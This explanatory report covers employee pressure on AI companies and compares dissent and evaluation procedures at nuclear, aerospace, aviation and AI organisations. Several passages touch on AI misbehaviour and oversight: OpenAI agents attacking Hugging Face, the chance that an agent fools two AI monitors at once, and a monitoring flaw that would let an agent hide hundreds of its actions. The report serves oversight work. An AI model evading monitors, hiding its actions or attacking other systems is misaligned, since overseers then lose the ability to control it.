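Colleagues can usually cover for one person who leaves, but the damage grows much faster than the number of departures. Suppose a company depends on 20 pieces of software, and three people understand each one. If one of them resigns, at least two people still understand every piece. If half the staff leave at random, the chance that a given piece loses all three is 1/8 (0.5³), so the company can expect two or three pieces that nobody understands. If 91% leave, it can expect about 15 (20 × 0.91³).

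Replacing the best AI researchers is also slow and expensive. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that these researchers are in extremely short supply and that competition to hire them pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to prioritize safety and accept regulation to keep these researchers.

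A company can fire one critic to deter others, but if it fires hundreds who have threatened to resign, it loses the same people it would have lost had they quit. Executives also find it harder to call a warning uninformed when their own chief scientist has signed it.

Hirschman argued that managers listen more to people who might leave. This applies to groups too, and rivals make the threat of leaving credible by offering jobs. But an employee may be willing to leave only if many others do. A public letter with a running count of signatures helps, because employees can see how many colleagues have signed before they commit themselves.

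This kind of pressure probably works only when the company needs these particular people soon, they have somewhere else to go, and they agree on a demand that their managers can grant. Giving in must also harm the company less than losing them would, so a threat to leave over a minor contract is stronger than the same threat over the company's main product.

US labour law protects most employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but it is much less clear whether it protects those who protest about what their company builds or whom it sells to.

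### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone footage. Google quietly joined as a contractor, and most of its staff learned of this only in early 2018. That April more than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build technology for warfare. More than 4,000 employees eventually signed, about 5% of the workforce, and about a dozen resigned.

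Google answered that its software only flagged images for people to review and was not for offensive use. But engineers could also hold up sensitive military contracts by refusing to do the work they required. Bloomberg reported that nine engineers had refused to build a security feature that Google needed to compete for such contracts, and that managers had postponed the feature.

In June Google told staff it would not renew the Maven contract when it ended the following year. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms, though it kept the option of other military work. In October it stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles.

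The Maven contract that Google gave up was reportedly worth at least $9 million, a tiny amount for the company, although internal e-mails suggested that it might lead to much larger contracts.

In 2018 the staff won a decision on Maven and a written rule, but no say over whether Google could later change the rule. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. It removed the limits on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025, and in April 2026 it signed the classified military agreement over which several DeepMind researchers later resigned.

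### OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. According to Fortune (2024), the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had led the effort. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the business, and its duty was to OpenAI's mission, not to investors. It was supposed to be able to stop a chief executive who put profit ahead of safety. But the board gave staff almost no details of what Altman had done.

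Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned in protest. Three days later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft. The Information reported this at 12:17 a.m. and, at 6:49 the same morning, reported that OpenAI's staff were threatening to quit, according to its *OpenAI's PR Challenge*. In their letter, the staff said they might join the new team at Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Sutskever.

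The staff were in a very strong position because Nadella had promised a job to anyone who wanted to leave. Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of a brain drain ended the crisis. If the directors had refused the staff's demands, they would have been in charge of a company with almost no employees. Altman returned within five days, and Sutskever and two other directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

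It is unclear how many people would have left. Business Insider later reported that many had not wanted to work at Microsoft and that some had felt pressure from colleagues to sign. Staff also had money at stake, because Altman's dismissal threatened a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Some of the 91% who signed may therefore not have thought the board was wrong.

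The board may well have been right to act. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about the safety of products. Two months later Toner said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information and had given the board inaccurate accounts of OpenAI's safety processes. Both statements could be true, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them about safety can't oversee it, even if no particular product worries them.

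OpenAI's staff knew little of this and had to decide within days. The board deserves some of the blame, since it expected them to accept a drastic decision without an explanation. Even Jan Leike publicly called on the board to resign, and six months later he left OpenAI over its treatment of safety. By then, three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman were gone. Staff pressure can evidently defeat formal oversight as well as support it, and some of the employees who helped defeat it may later wish it were still in place.

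### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* includes the full text. The signers warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. They wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support work with other countries on the technical and political means needed for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

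akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that evening, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The total reached 1,224 the next day and 1,324 by early August, according to Willison. Andrew Trask compared an early count with the number of people who gave each company as their employer on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
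| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough, because LinkedIn profiles can be out of date and it is not always clear who works on AI. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, a researcher whom OpenAI later dismissed, put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10% of all staff at frontier AI companies. That would mean the companies employ about 14,000 to 17,000 people, but the three in the table alone employ about 26,000.

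Senior people were much more likely to sign. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. Anthropic said it supported the petition. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to slow AI development and it hoped to help build the means to do so. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026).

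A petition puts little pressure on an employer that helped write it. The signers of this one made their request to the government and did not threaten to leave. The petition is therefore a poor test of whether staff can constrain a company, though it is good evidence that many well-informed people expect AI progress to speed up and are worried about it.

The signers had a good reason to go to the government, since their managers could not grant what they wanted most, a slowdown across the industry. Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, whatever its rivals do, although all of them might prefer that everybody slowed down. Even if Anthropic's staff persuaded Amodei to slow down, they could not make OpenAI follow.

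The letter's broad wording also hides disagreements. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks companies have to coordinate a slowdown to survive, whereas his colleague Dean Ball signed without knowing whether one will ever be necessary. Nate Soares complained that the signers had played down the danger. He argued that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge was safe, the authorities would close it immediately. thezvi partly agreed, but thought blunter wording would have put off many of the signers.

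The six people in the earlier list of resignations who left after July had all signed the letter: Josh Engels, Jacob Coxon, Bilal Chughtai, Andreas Kirsch, Sofia Liguori and Vie McCoy. So each had spoken up before leaving, although the letter was a request to Washington, not an objection to their employers. They are only six of more than a thousand signers, and they became well known partly because they were worried, so their departures do not show that signers leave more often than their colleagues.

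There is little evidence that the letter has changed anything. In late September six technology executives signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump that included independent auditors, but the letter's signers wanted an international effort.

### Brockman's donation and the state bills

The best-documented case of pressure on an AI company in 2026 involved Brockman, who had returned to OpenAI with Altman. He and his wife gave $25 million and pledged another $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules it thinks would "unduly constrain or delay AI development".

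In May, staff questioned Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, about the political group Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed a public statement to employees on 1 June. In the statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it. Some researchers welcomed this, but Transformer complained that OpenAI had left out Lehane's part in setting up Leading the Future.

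*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which supports candidates who want stricter safety rules. At the end of September, the New York Times reported that the Brockmans had abandoned their second donation.

The seven employees had given less than 1% of what the Brockmans had already given to the other side, so their money can hardly explain the change. Brockman gave his own explanation in an internal message quoted in Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats*. He wrote that the group kept reflecting on the company and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". This is good evidence that his colleagues' objections mattered. But he also seems to have worried about OpenAI's reputation, and Representative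 Greg Casar credited progressives who had campaigned against the group.

The staff also succeeded only partly. Leading the Future kept the first $25 million, and in October it was spending millions of dollars to influence at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

Researchers and other employees also told Curi they had helped push OpenAI to change its position on state AI laws. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had supported a ten-year ban on states making their own AI rules, which the Senate rejected. By October 2026 it had backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent auditing.

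OpenAI gave her a different explanation. A spokesperson said the company has a lot of internal debate, but that its positions ultimately depend on "what we're seeing in our own technology" and how fast that technology is advancing. People close to the companies gave a third explanation, which was that executives had noticed the political backlash against AI, expected some regulation anyway and wanted to make it as favourable as possible.

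These explanations are compatible, and all are probably partly true. One way to separate them would be to look at companies where few researchers have objected in public. If those companies also started to support state bills in 2026, OpenAI might well have changed its position even without pressure from its staff.

Researchers at Anthropic complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, according to Curi. She also cites the colleagues who publicly endorsed Coxon's concerns when he resigned.

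Curi's sources say policymakers are frustrated with AI companies that switch between opposing and supporting a proposal. One source close to the Trump administration said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy, although a White House official called it an incredible partner. The complaint is reasonable, because an official who makes a deal with an executive needs to know whether the deal will survive objections from the company's researchers. But those researchers can also make a company's promises more reliable, since they may protest if it breaks one.

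OpenAI does not tolerate everything. It announced the dismissal of its three safety researchers the day before Curi's article appeared.

### Whether staff should count as part of governance

Staff can see problems earlier and act faster than other overseers. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, say they have found dangers in unreleased models. Wiblin argues that events in AI may soon move too fast for governments to pass laws in time, so the public will need people inside the companies who object loudly.

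The most obvious objection to staff pressure is that nobody elected the employees. They also differ from the public in many ways, including wealth. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that Anthropic employees had given more than $880,000 to political campaigns by the end of March 2026, an average of over $12,500 per donor. Executives are not elected either, so staff who block their decisions are at least limiting a power that the public never granted. This defence does not apply to OpenAI's 2023 crisis, when staff overrode the board that was supposed to put the company's mission before its profits.

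Staff also own shares. An employee with $5 million in shares could lose $500,000 by demanding a long delay that would reduce their value by 10%. Signing a letter to the government costs her almost nothing, so we should expect staff to press harder for rules that bind every company than for restraint by their own employer.

Staff may also be wrong about the risk, and OpenAI's employees had very little information when they called on the board to resign in 2023. Pressure for independent audits is therefore easier to defend than pressure to replace a board. An auditor may find that staff have exaggerated a danger, but the change of directors at OpenAI was hard to undo.

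The last objection is that staff may lose their leverage because companies will need them less as AI does more of the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate warrants caution because Anthropic defined "leading" itself, used its own models as raters, and counted work that people still supervised.

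Even if the 26% figure is taken at face value, the threat of a mass departure would remain. In the earlier example, 15 of the 20 pieces of software had no expert left after 91% of the staff had gone. If AI could take over 26% of those 15, 11 would still have no expert. If it could take over 90%, only one or two would be left without one, and the company might decide to let the staff leave.

But somebody would still have to check the AI's work. The few people able to do that could end up with more leverage than any researcher has now, especially if the company does not understand its models well enough to trust them without supervision. The company might also find a small group easier to win over with money.

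## Procedures for handling dissent about safety

An open letter needs hundreds of signatures before managers have to take it seriously. Nuclear regulators and NASA have procedures that let a single engineer object to a decision and get an answer, and American aviation has a procedure for reporting hazards in confidence. These procedures have a mixed record, and AI companies have copied only parts of them.

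### Differing opinions at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear plants. It expects staff who disagree about safety to talk to colleagues and supervisors first. If that fails, they can use one of two formal procedures, depending on whether the agency has already made a decision on the issue.

While a document is still a draft, an employee can file a non-concurrence, a written statement of why she disagrees with it. The responsible managers normally have to answer it before they issue the document. Once the agency has settled its position, she can file a differing professional opinion (DPO), which NRC (2015) defines as a "conscientious expression" of a judgement that differs from an established staff view, agency practice or management decision. Contractors can also file a DPO, and the person filing does not have to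 prove that the position will cause harm.

A DPO goes through these steps:

1. A programme manager checks that it is the kind of disagreement the procedure covers.
2. A senior manager, usually the head of the office concerned, appoints a panel of about three people who did not work on the decision. The employee can propose candidates for one of the places.
3. The panel agrees with her on a summary of her concerns, investigates them and sends the senior manager a report.
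4. The senior manager decides and explains the decision in writing.
5. If she still disagrees, she can appeal to the top of the agency.

The panel is fairly independent, but the person who decides may run the office that took the disputed position. The latest directive, NRC (2023), also lets deputy directors decide and adds a faster route for some cases. The employee can still go to the agency's inspector general or Congress.

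Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 2015 rules, the goal was to decide on a differing professional opinion (DPO) within 120 days of accepting it, which can be too slow to affect the risk in question. In December 2016, one of two emergency generators for a reactor at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona exploded during a test. Lochbaum (2017) explains in *NRC’s Decision Making* that the licence allowed the reactor to run for 10 days with only one generator. The NRC extended this to 21 days and then to 62, and some of its staff filed DPOs against the extensions. Even if they had filed on the day of the explosion, a decision on day 120 would have come about two months after the 62-day limit.

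Staff don't use these procedures often. An NRC poster shows no more than 25 non-concurrences in any year from 2007 to 2019, at an agency of roughly 3,000 to 4,000 people. This could mean that informal conversations settle most disagreements, or that people are afraid to file.

Filing a DPO also doesn't guarantee that the NRC will agree. In 2013 Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that the reactors should shut down until their owner showed they could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The NRC rejected his DPO and then his appeal. But it had to answer his technical argument in writing, and the public could later read both sides.

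The NRC is now trying to make the process faster. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) quotes Mike King, the NRC's head of operations, as saying these debates lead to "a better, more defensible, more technically rigorous decision". But non-concurrences had been taking 59 business days, and Congress wanted any effect on schedules to match the safety significance of the disagreement. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes advanced reactors, had also recommended faster decisions and more ways to end a case early.

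Spending less time on minor disputes makes sense. But the new approach requires someone to judge how important a disagreement is before anyone has fully investigated it, and its importance is often what people disagree about.

### NASA's technical authorities

After foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's wing during its launch in January 2003, engineers tried three times to get images of the damage, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had been expected to prove that the situation was unsafe, much like Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch. It recommended that NASA create a technical authority that would control safety requirements and waivers and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

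NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety, and health and medicine. Their staff work alongside a project but do not depend on its manager for funding. If a decision would expose people to extra risk, the technical authorities have to agree that the risk is acceptable, and the people who would take it, such as the crew, have to consent.

At NASA, anyone on a project who disagrees with a decision can either support it anyway or ask for a formal dissent. Both parties to a formal dissent write down the facts they agree on and their separate positions, then take them to the next level of project and technical management. If the dispute continues, it can go all the way up to NASA's administrator.

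NASA's rules call for resolving a dissent before the decision takes effect "whenever possible", but set no fixed deadline. The project manager may go ahead in the meantime if she thinks this is best for the project, but she must tell the next level of management.

The procedure had a public test before the launch of the shuttle Discovery in July 2006. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against flying because more foam might come off the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and the shuttle flew and returned safely. Scolese and O'Connor had put their objections on record but had not appealed, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged.

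One safe flight is weak evidence that Griffin was right. But he knew who disagreed and why, whereas the most senior launch officials in 1986 never heard about Thiokol's objections. So the procedure probably makes it harder for officials to launch without knowing about a warning, even if it can't ensure that they make the right decision.

### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching Dulles airport near Washington and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake in the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

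The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to spread such warnings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, funds it, but NASA runs it because few pilots would report their own mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others can file reports. NASA's analysts read each report, sometimes call the person who filed it for details, and remove anything that would identify that person. If a hazard looks urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or others who could fix it.

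People who report also get limited immunity. Suppose a pilot flies into restricted airspace and files a report within 10 days. The FAA can still find that she broke the rules if it learns of the violation another way, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence. The immunity applies only if the violation was not deliberate, did not involve a crime or an accident, and did not show that she was unqualified. She must also have had no violation in the previous five years.

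The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. This volume suggests that people trust the system, though the immunity also gives them a selfish reason to file.

It is harder to tell how many accidents the system has prevented. NASA can pass on a warning but can't make anyone act on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Pilots had reported close calls with helicopters there. Investigators later found that helicopters and airliners had come fairly close to one another near the airport more than 15,000 times in about three years.

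A similar system might help AI companies learn from honest mistakes, such as giving an agent access to a server it should not have reached. It would help less with an engineer who thinks her company's next model is too dangerous to train, because nobody would have to answer her.

### Boeing's reporting channels

Boeing had formal channels for raising safety concerns, including an internal system called Speak Up, which it introduced in 2019 after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Congress ordered a review of the company's safety culture by an expert panel, which interviewed more than 250 people and examined seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. The FAA published the panel's report in February 2024.

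It found a "disconnect" between what senior managers and other employees said about safety. Many employees did not know which reporting system to use or when. Some doubted that Speak Up would keep them anonymous, and a report could go to managers in the same chain of command as the person who filed it. Employees often preferred to tell their own manager.

The panel also looked at Boeing employees who approve designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganized their management to make interference harder, but the panel found that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs.

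Boeing said it had taken important steps to encourage staff to speak up but had more work to do. Two months later it said reports through its Speak Up channel had risen by more than 500% compared with the same period of 2023. That is probably a good sign, since a low number of reports can reflect fear. But a door plug had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, so staff may have had more to report or felt that managers were finally listening.

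Boeing's experience shows that a hotline and a ban on retaliation are not enough. Employees also have to believe that someone outside their chain of command will judge their report, and that their manager can't use next year's pay to punish them.

### David Robinson's resignation and proposal

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and supervised the safety reports for 12 of its launches. C5N's *Renunció otro especialista en seguridad de OpenAI* reports that he also led the writing of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company assesses severe risks. He explained why he left in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026.

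*OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the departing staffer's view that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". He thought this approach no longer worked because errors could do more damage as models became more capable. He described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but said the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care.

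A former OpenAI employee wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He wrote that AI companies don't know how to do this, but that other people do.

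Robinson did not think copying rules would be enough. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he also called for a new science of controlling autonomous AI. He admitted he was still working out how to put his proposal into practice. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

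His resignation is better evidence about OpenAI's working habits than about the inner workings of its models. Someone who supervised 12 safety reports would know how much time people had to write and check them.

### Whether nuclear methods suit AI models

The main objection to Robinson's proposal is that nuclear engineers understand their reactors far better than AI developers understand their models. Nuclear engineers can calculate how fast a chain reaction will grow, how heat affects it and how much the control rods will slow it. Nobody can calculate whether a model will attack another company during a test.

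Redundancy, the practice of adding backups, helps less when a shared cause can disable all of them. Suppose that each of a plant's two emergency generators fails to start 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both will fail 1 time in 10,000. But if a shared cause, such as bad fuel, also stops both generators 1 time in 1,000, both will fail about 11 times in 10,000. Engineers can use decades of records to estimate how often generators fail and how often they fail together.

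An AI company might similarly use two AI monitors to watch an agent. If each misses 1% of dangerous actions and their failures are independent, only 1 in 10,000 dangerous actions will get past both. But monitors trained on similar data may miss the same actions, and a capable agent may look for actions that fool both. The company can measure shared failures in tests, but it doesn't know whether the results will hold for a new model.

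This is a strong reason not to borrow the nuclear industry's numbers, but a weaker reason not to borrow its habits. Three Mile Island's operators understood reactor physics, yet a combination of small faults still baffled them. If engineers who understand their system fairly well need backups and slow planning, people who understand theirs much less seem to need them even more. A procedure for dissent also doesn't require a complete theory of the system, since the NRC's panels exist for questions on which experts disagree.

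Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, makes a different case against copying mature industries. He argues that it could take decades to develop rigorous risk management for AI, so companies should adopt rough safety practices early and keep improving them. (He joined Anthropic, which works in roughly this way, the following year.)

Karnofsky and Robinson are partly talking about different things. A company can use trial and error to improve its safety policy without using it to find out which models are dangerous. But early versions of a policy will contain mistakes, so Karnofsky's approach works only if those mistakes are survivable. Robinson evidently thinks this is becoming less likely.

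### Reporting policies at AI companies

By December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had internal channels for reporting concerns, and California law requires large AI developers to offer an anonymous channel.

OpenAI's published "Raising Concerns" policy allows employees to go to managers, the legal or human resources teams, or an anonymous hotline, and forbids retaliation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments, provides for anonymous reports that the company is not following it, with protection from retaliation and a route to the board. Google DeepMind's staff can use Google's channels, including a helpline that accepts anonymous reports.

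These channels suit someone who has seen a colleague break a rule. Anthropic's procedure, for example, covers breaches of its own policy, so an employee who thinks the policy is too weak may have no breach to report. None of the three companies appears to have published a procedure like the NRC's, in which a panel must investigate a technical disagreement and a named manager must answer it. They may have unpublished ones, but outsiders can't tell how well those work.

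### METR's staff inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun working inside the company as evaluators. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the evaluators have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architectures.

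Anthropic's staff may talk to the independent evaluators as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. A worried employee can therefore consult an outside expert without breaking the company's rules, unless her worry is about an architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic normally does not share architectures with the evaluators, because they may also work for other companies, but that it tries to do so, after internal approval, when there is a good enough reason. The METR team also may not share what it learns with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

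METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) notes that METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Evaluators on the lowest of the company's three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

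Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that Anthropic chose METR, while a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. METR also can't order Anthropic to do anything.

METR's first big report since the announcement shows the value and limits of such access. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that the report, published on 5 November after an 11-week investigation, found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and described powerful models that Anthropic had not released. Outsiders could hardly have learned this without access. But thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's statement that some of the findings that "most informed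 our conclusions about risk" were redacted, so readers have to take part of METR's reasoning on trust.

### OpenAI's pilot and its later contracts

OpenAI tried a smaller arrangement from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI escorted them on site and that their company devices never left the building. The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes.

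OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some findings, but the agreement barred the evaluators from independently disclosing them. METR's *Updates* lists a similar three-week test at Anthropic in March, which also found new weaknesses in the company's monitoring.

The contracts that OpenAI signed in November with four assessors vary a lot. thezvi quotes many of the terms:

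| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI can withhold information and request redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run at first, narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
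| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo can publish unfavourable conclusions and explain how redactions affect them. It can publish an employee's statement only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A frightened employee is unlikely to use a channel like that, especially after OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said employees help outside assessors find their blind spots.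 OpenAI answered that assessors can ask it to approve more people, that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of an assessor's team. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) The criticism is fair, but a company needs some say over who enters its offices. It could keep a veto for security reasons and let someone else review how it uses the veto.

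California sued OpenAI the week of the announcement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state's claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The claim is unproven, but a court can order OpenAI to hand over documents, which none of the company's assessors can do.

### The procedures compared

The table compares the procedures on four questions. For AI companies, it covers only what they have made public.

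| Procedure | Can someone raise a concern without proof of harm? | Is the judge independent? | Can work stop meanwhile? | Does anyone record the outcome? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NRC differing views | Yes | Partly: separate panel, but a senior manager decides | A draft normally waits; a settled decision need not | Yes, and sometimes publicly |
| NASA formal dissent | Yes | Partly: separate technical staff, but NASA's administrator has the last word | Usually, but the manager may go ahead | Yes |
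| Aviation reports | Yes | NASA is independent of the FAA but makes no ruling | No | It keeps the report, but nobody has to answer it |
| Boeing's Speak Up in 2024 | Yes | Often not | Not automatically | Internally |
| AI companies' own channels | Usually, though some cover only rule-breaking | Not clearly | No published right to a pause | Internally |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, in conversation | Mostly, but Anthropic chose it | No | METR can publish, with redactions |
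| OpenAI's assessors | Yes, for approved staff | Partly | No | Varies by contract |

Almost none of these procedures require proof of harm, so an engineer who can say only that a danger might exist could use nearly all of them. The biggest difference from the NRC and NASA is that nobody at the AI companies has to answer her by a set date or pause the work in the meantime. An evaluator may eventually publish a report that supports her.

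Letting any researcher delay a launch for a week could make launches very slow. If 20 researchers did so one after another, the company would lose 20 weeks. A small panel could limit the delays by deciding within two days whether each objection deserved a week, while preparations for the launch continued. If the panel agreed with only 2 of the 20, the company would lose about two weeks.

The panel would sometimes be wrong. It would need members who understand the model but don't report to the person in charge of the launch. METR's staff at Anthropic already nearly fit that description, although Anthropic has not announced any plan to let them delay a launch.
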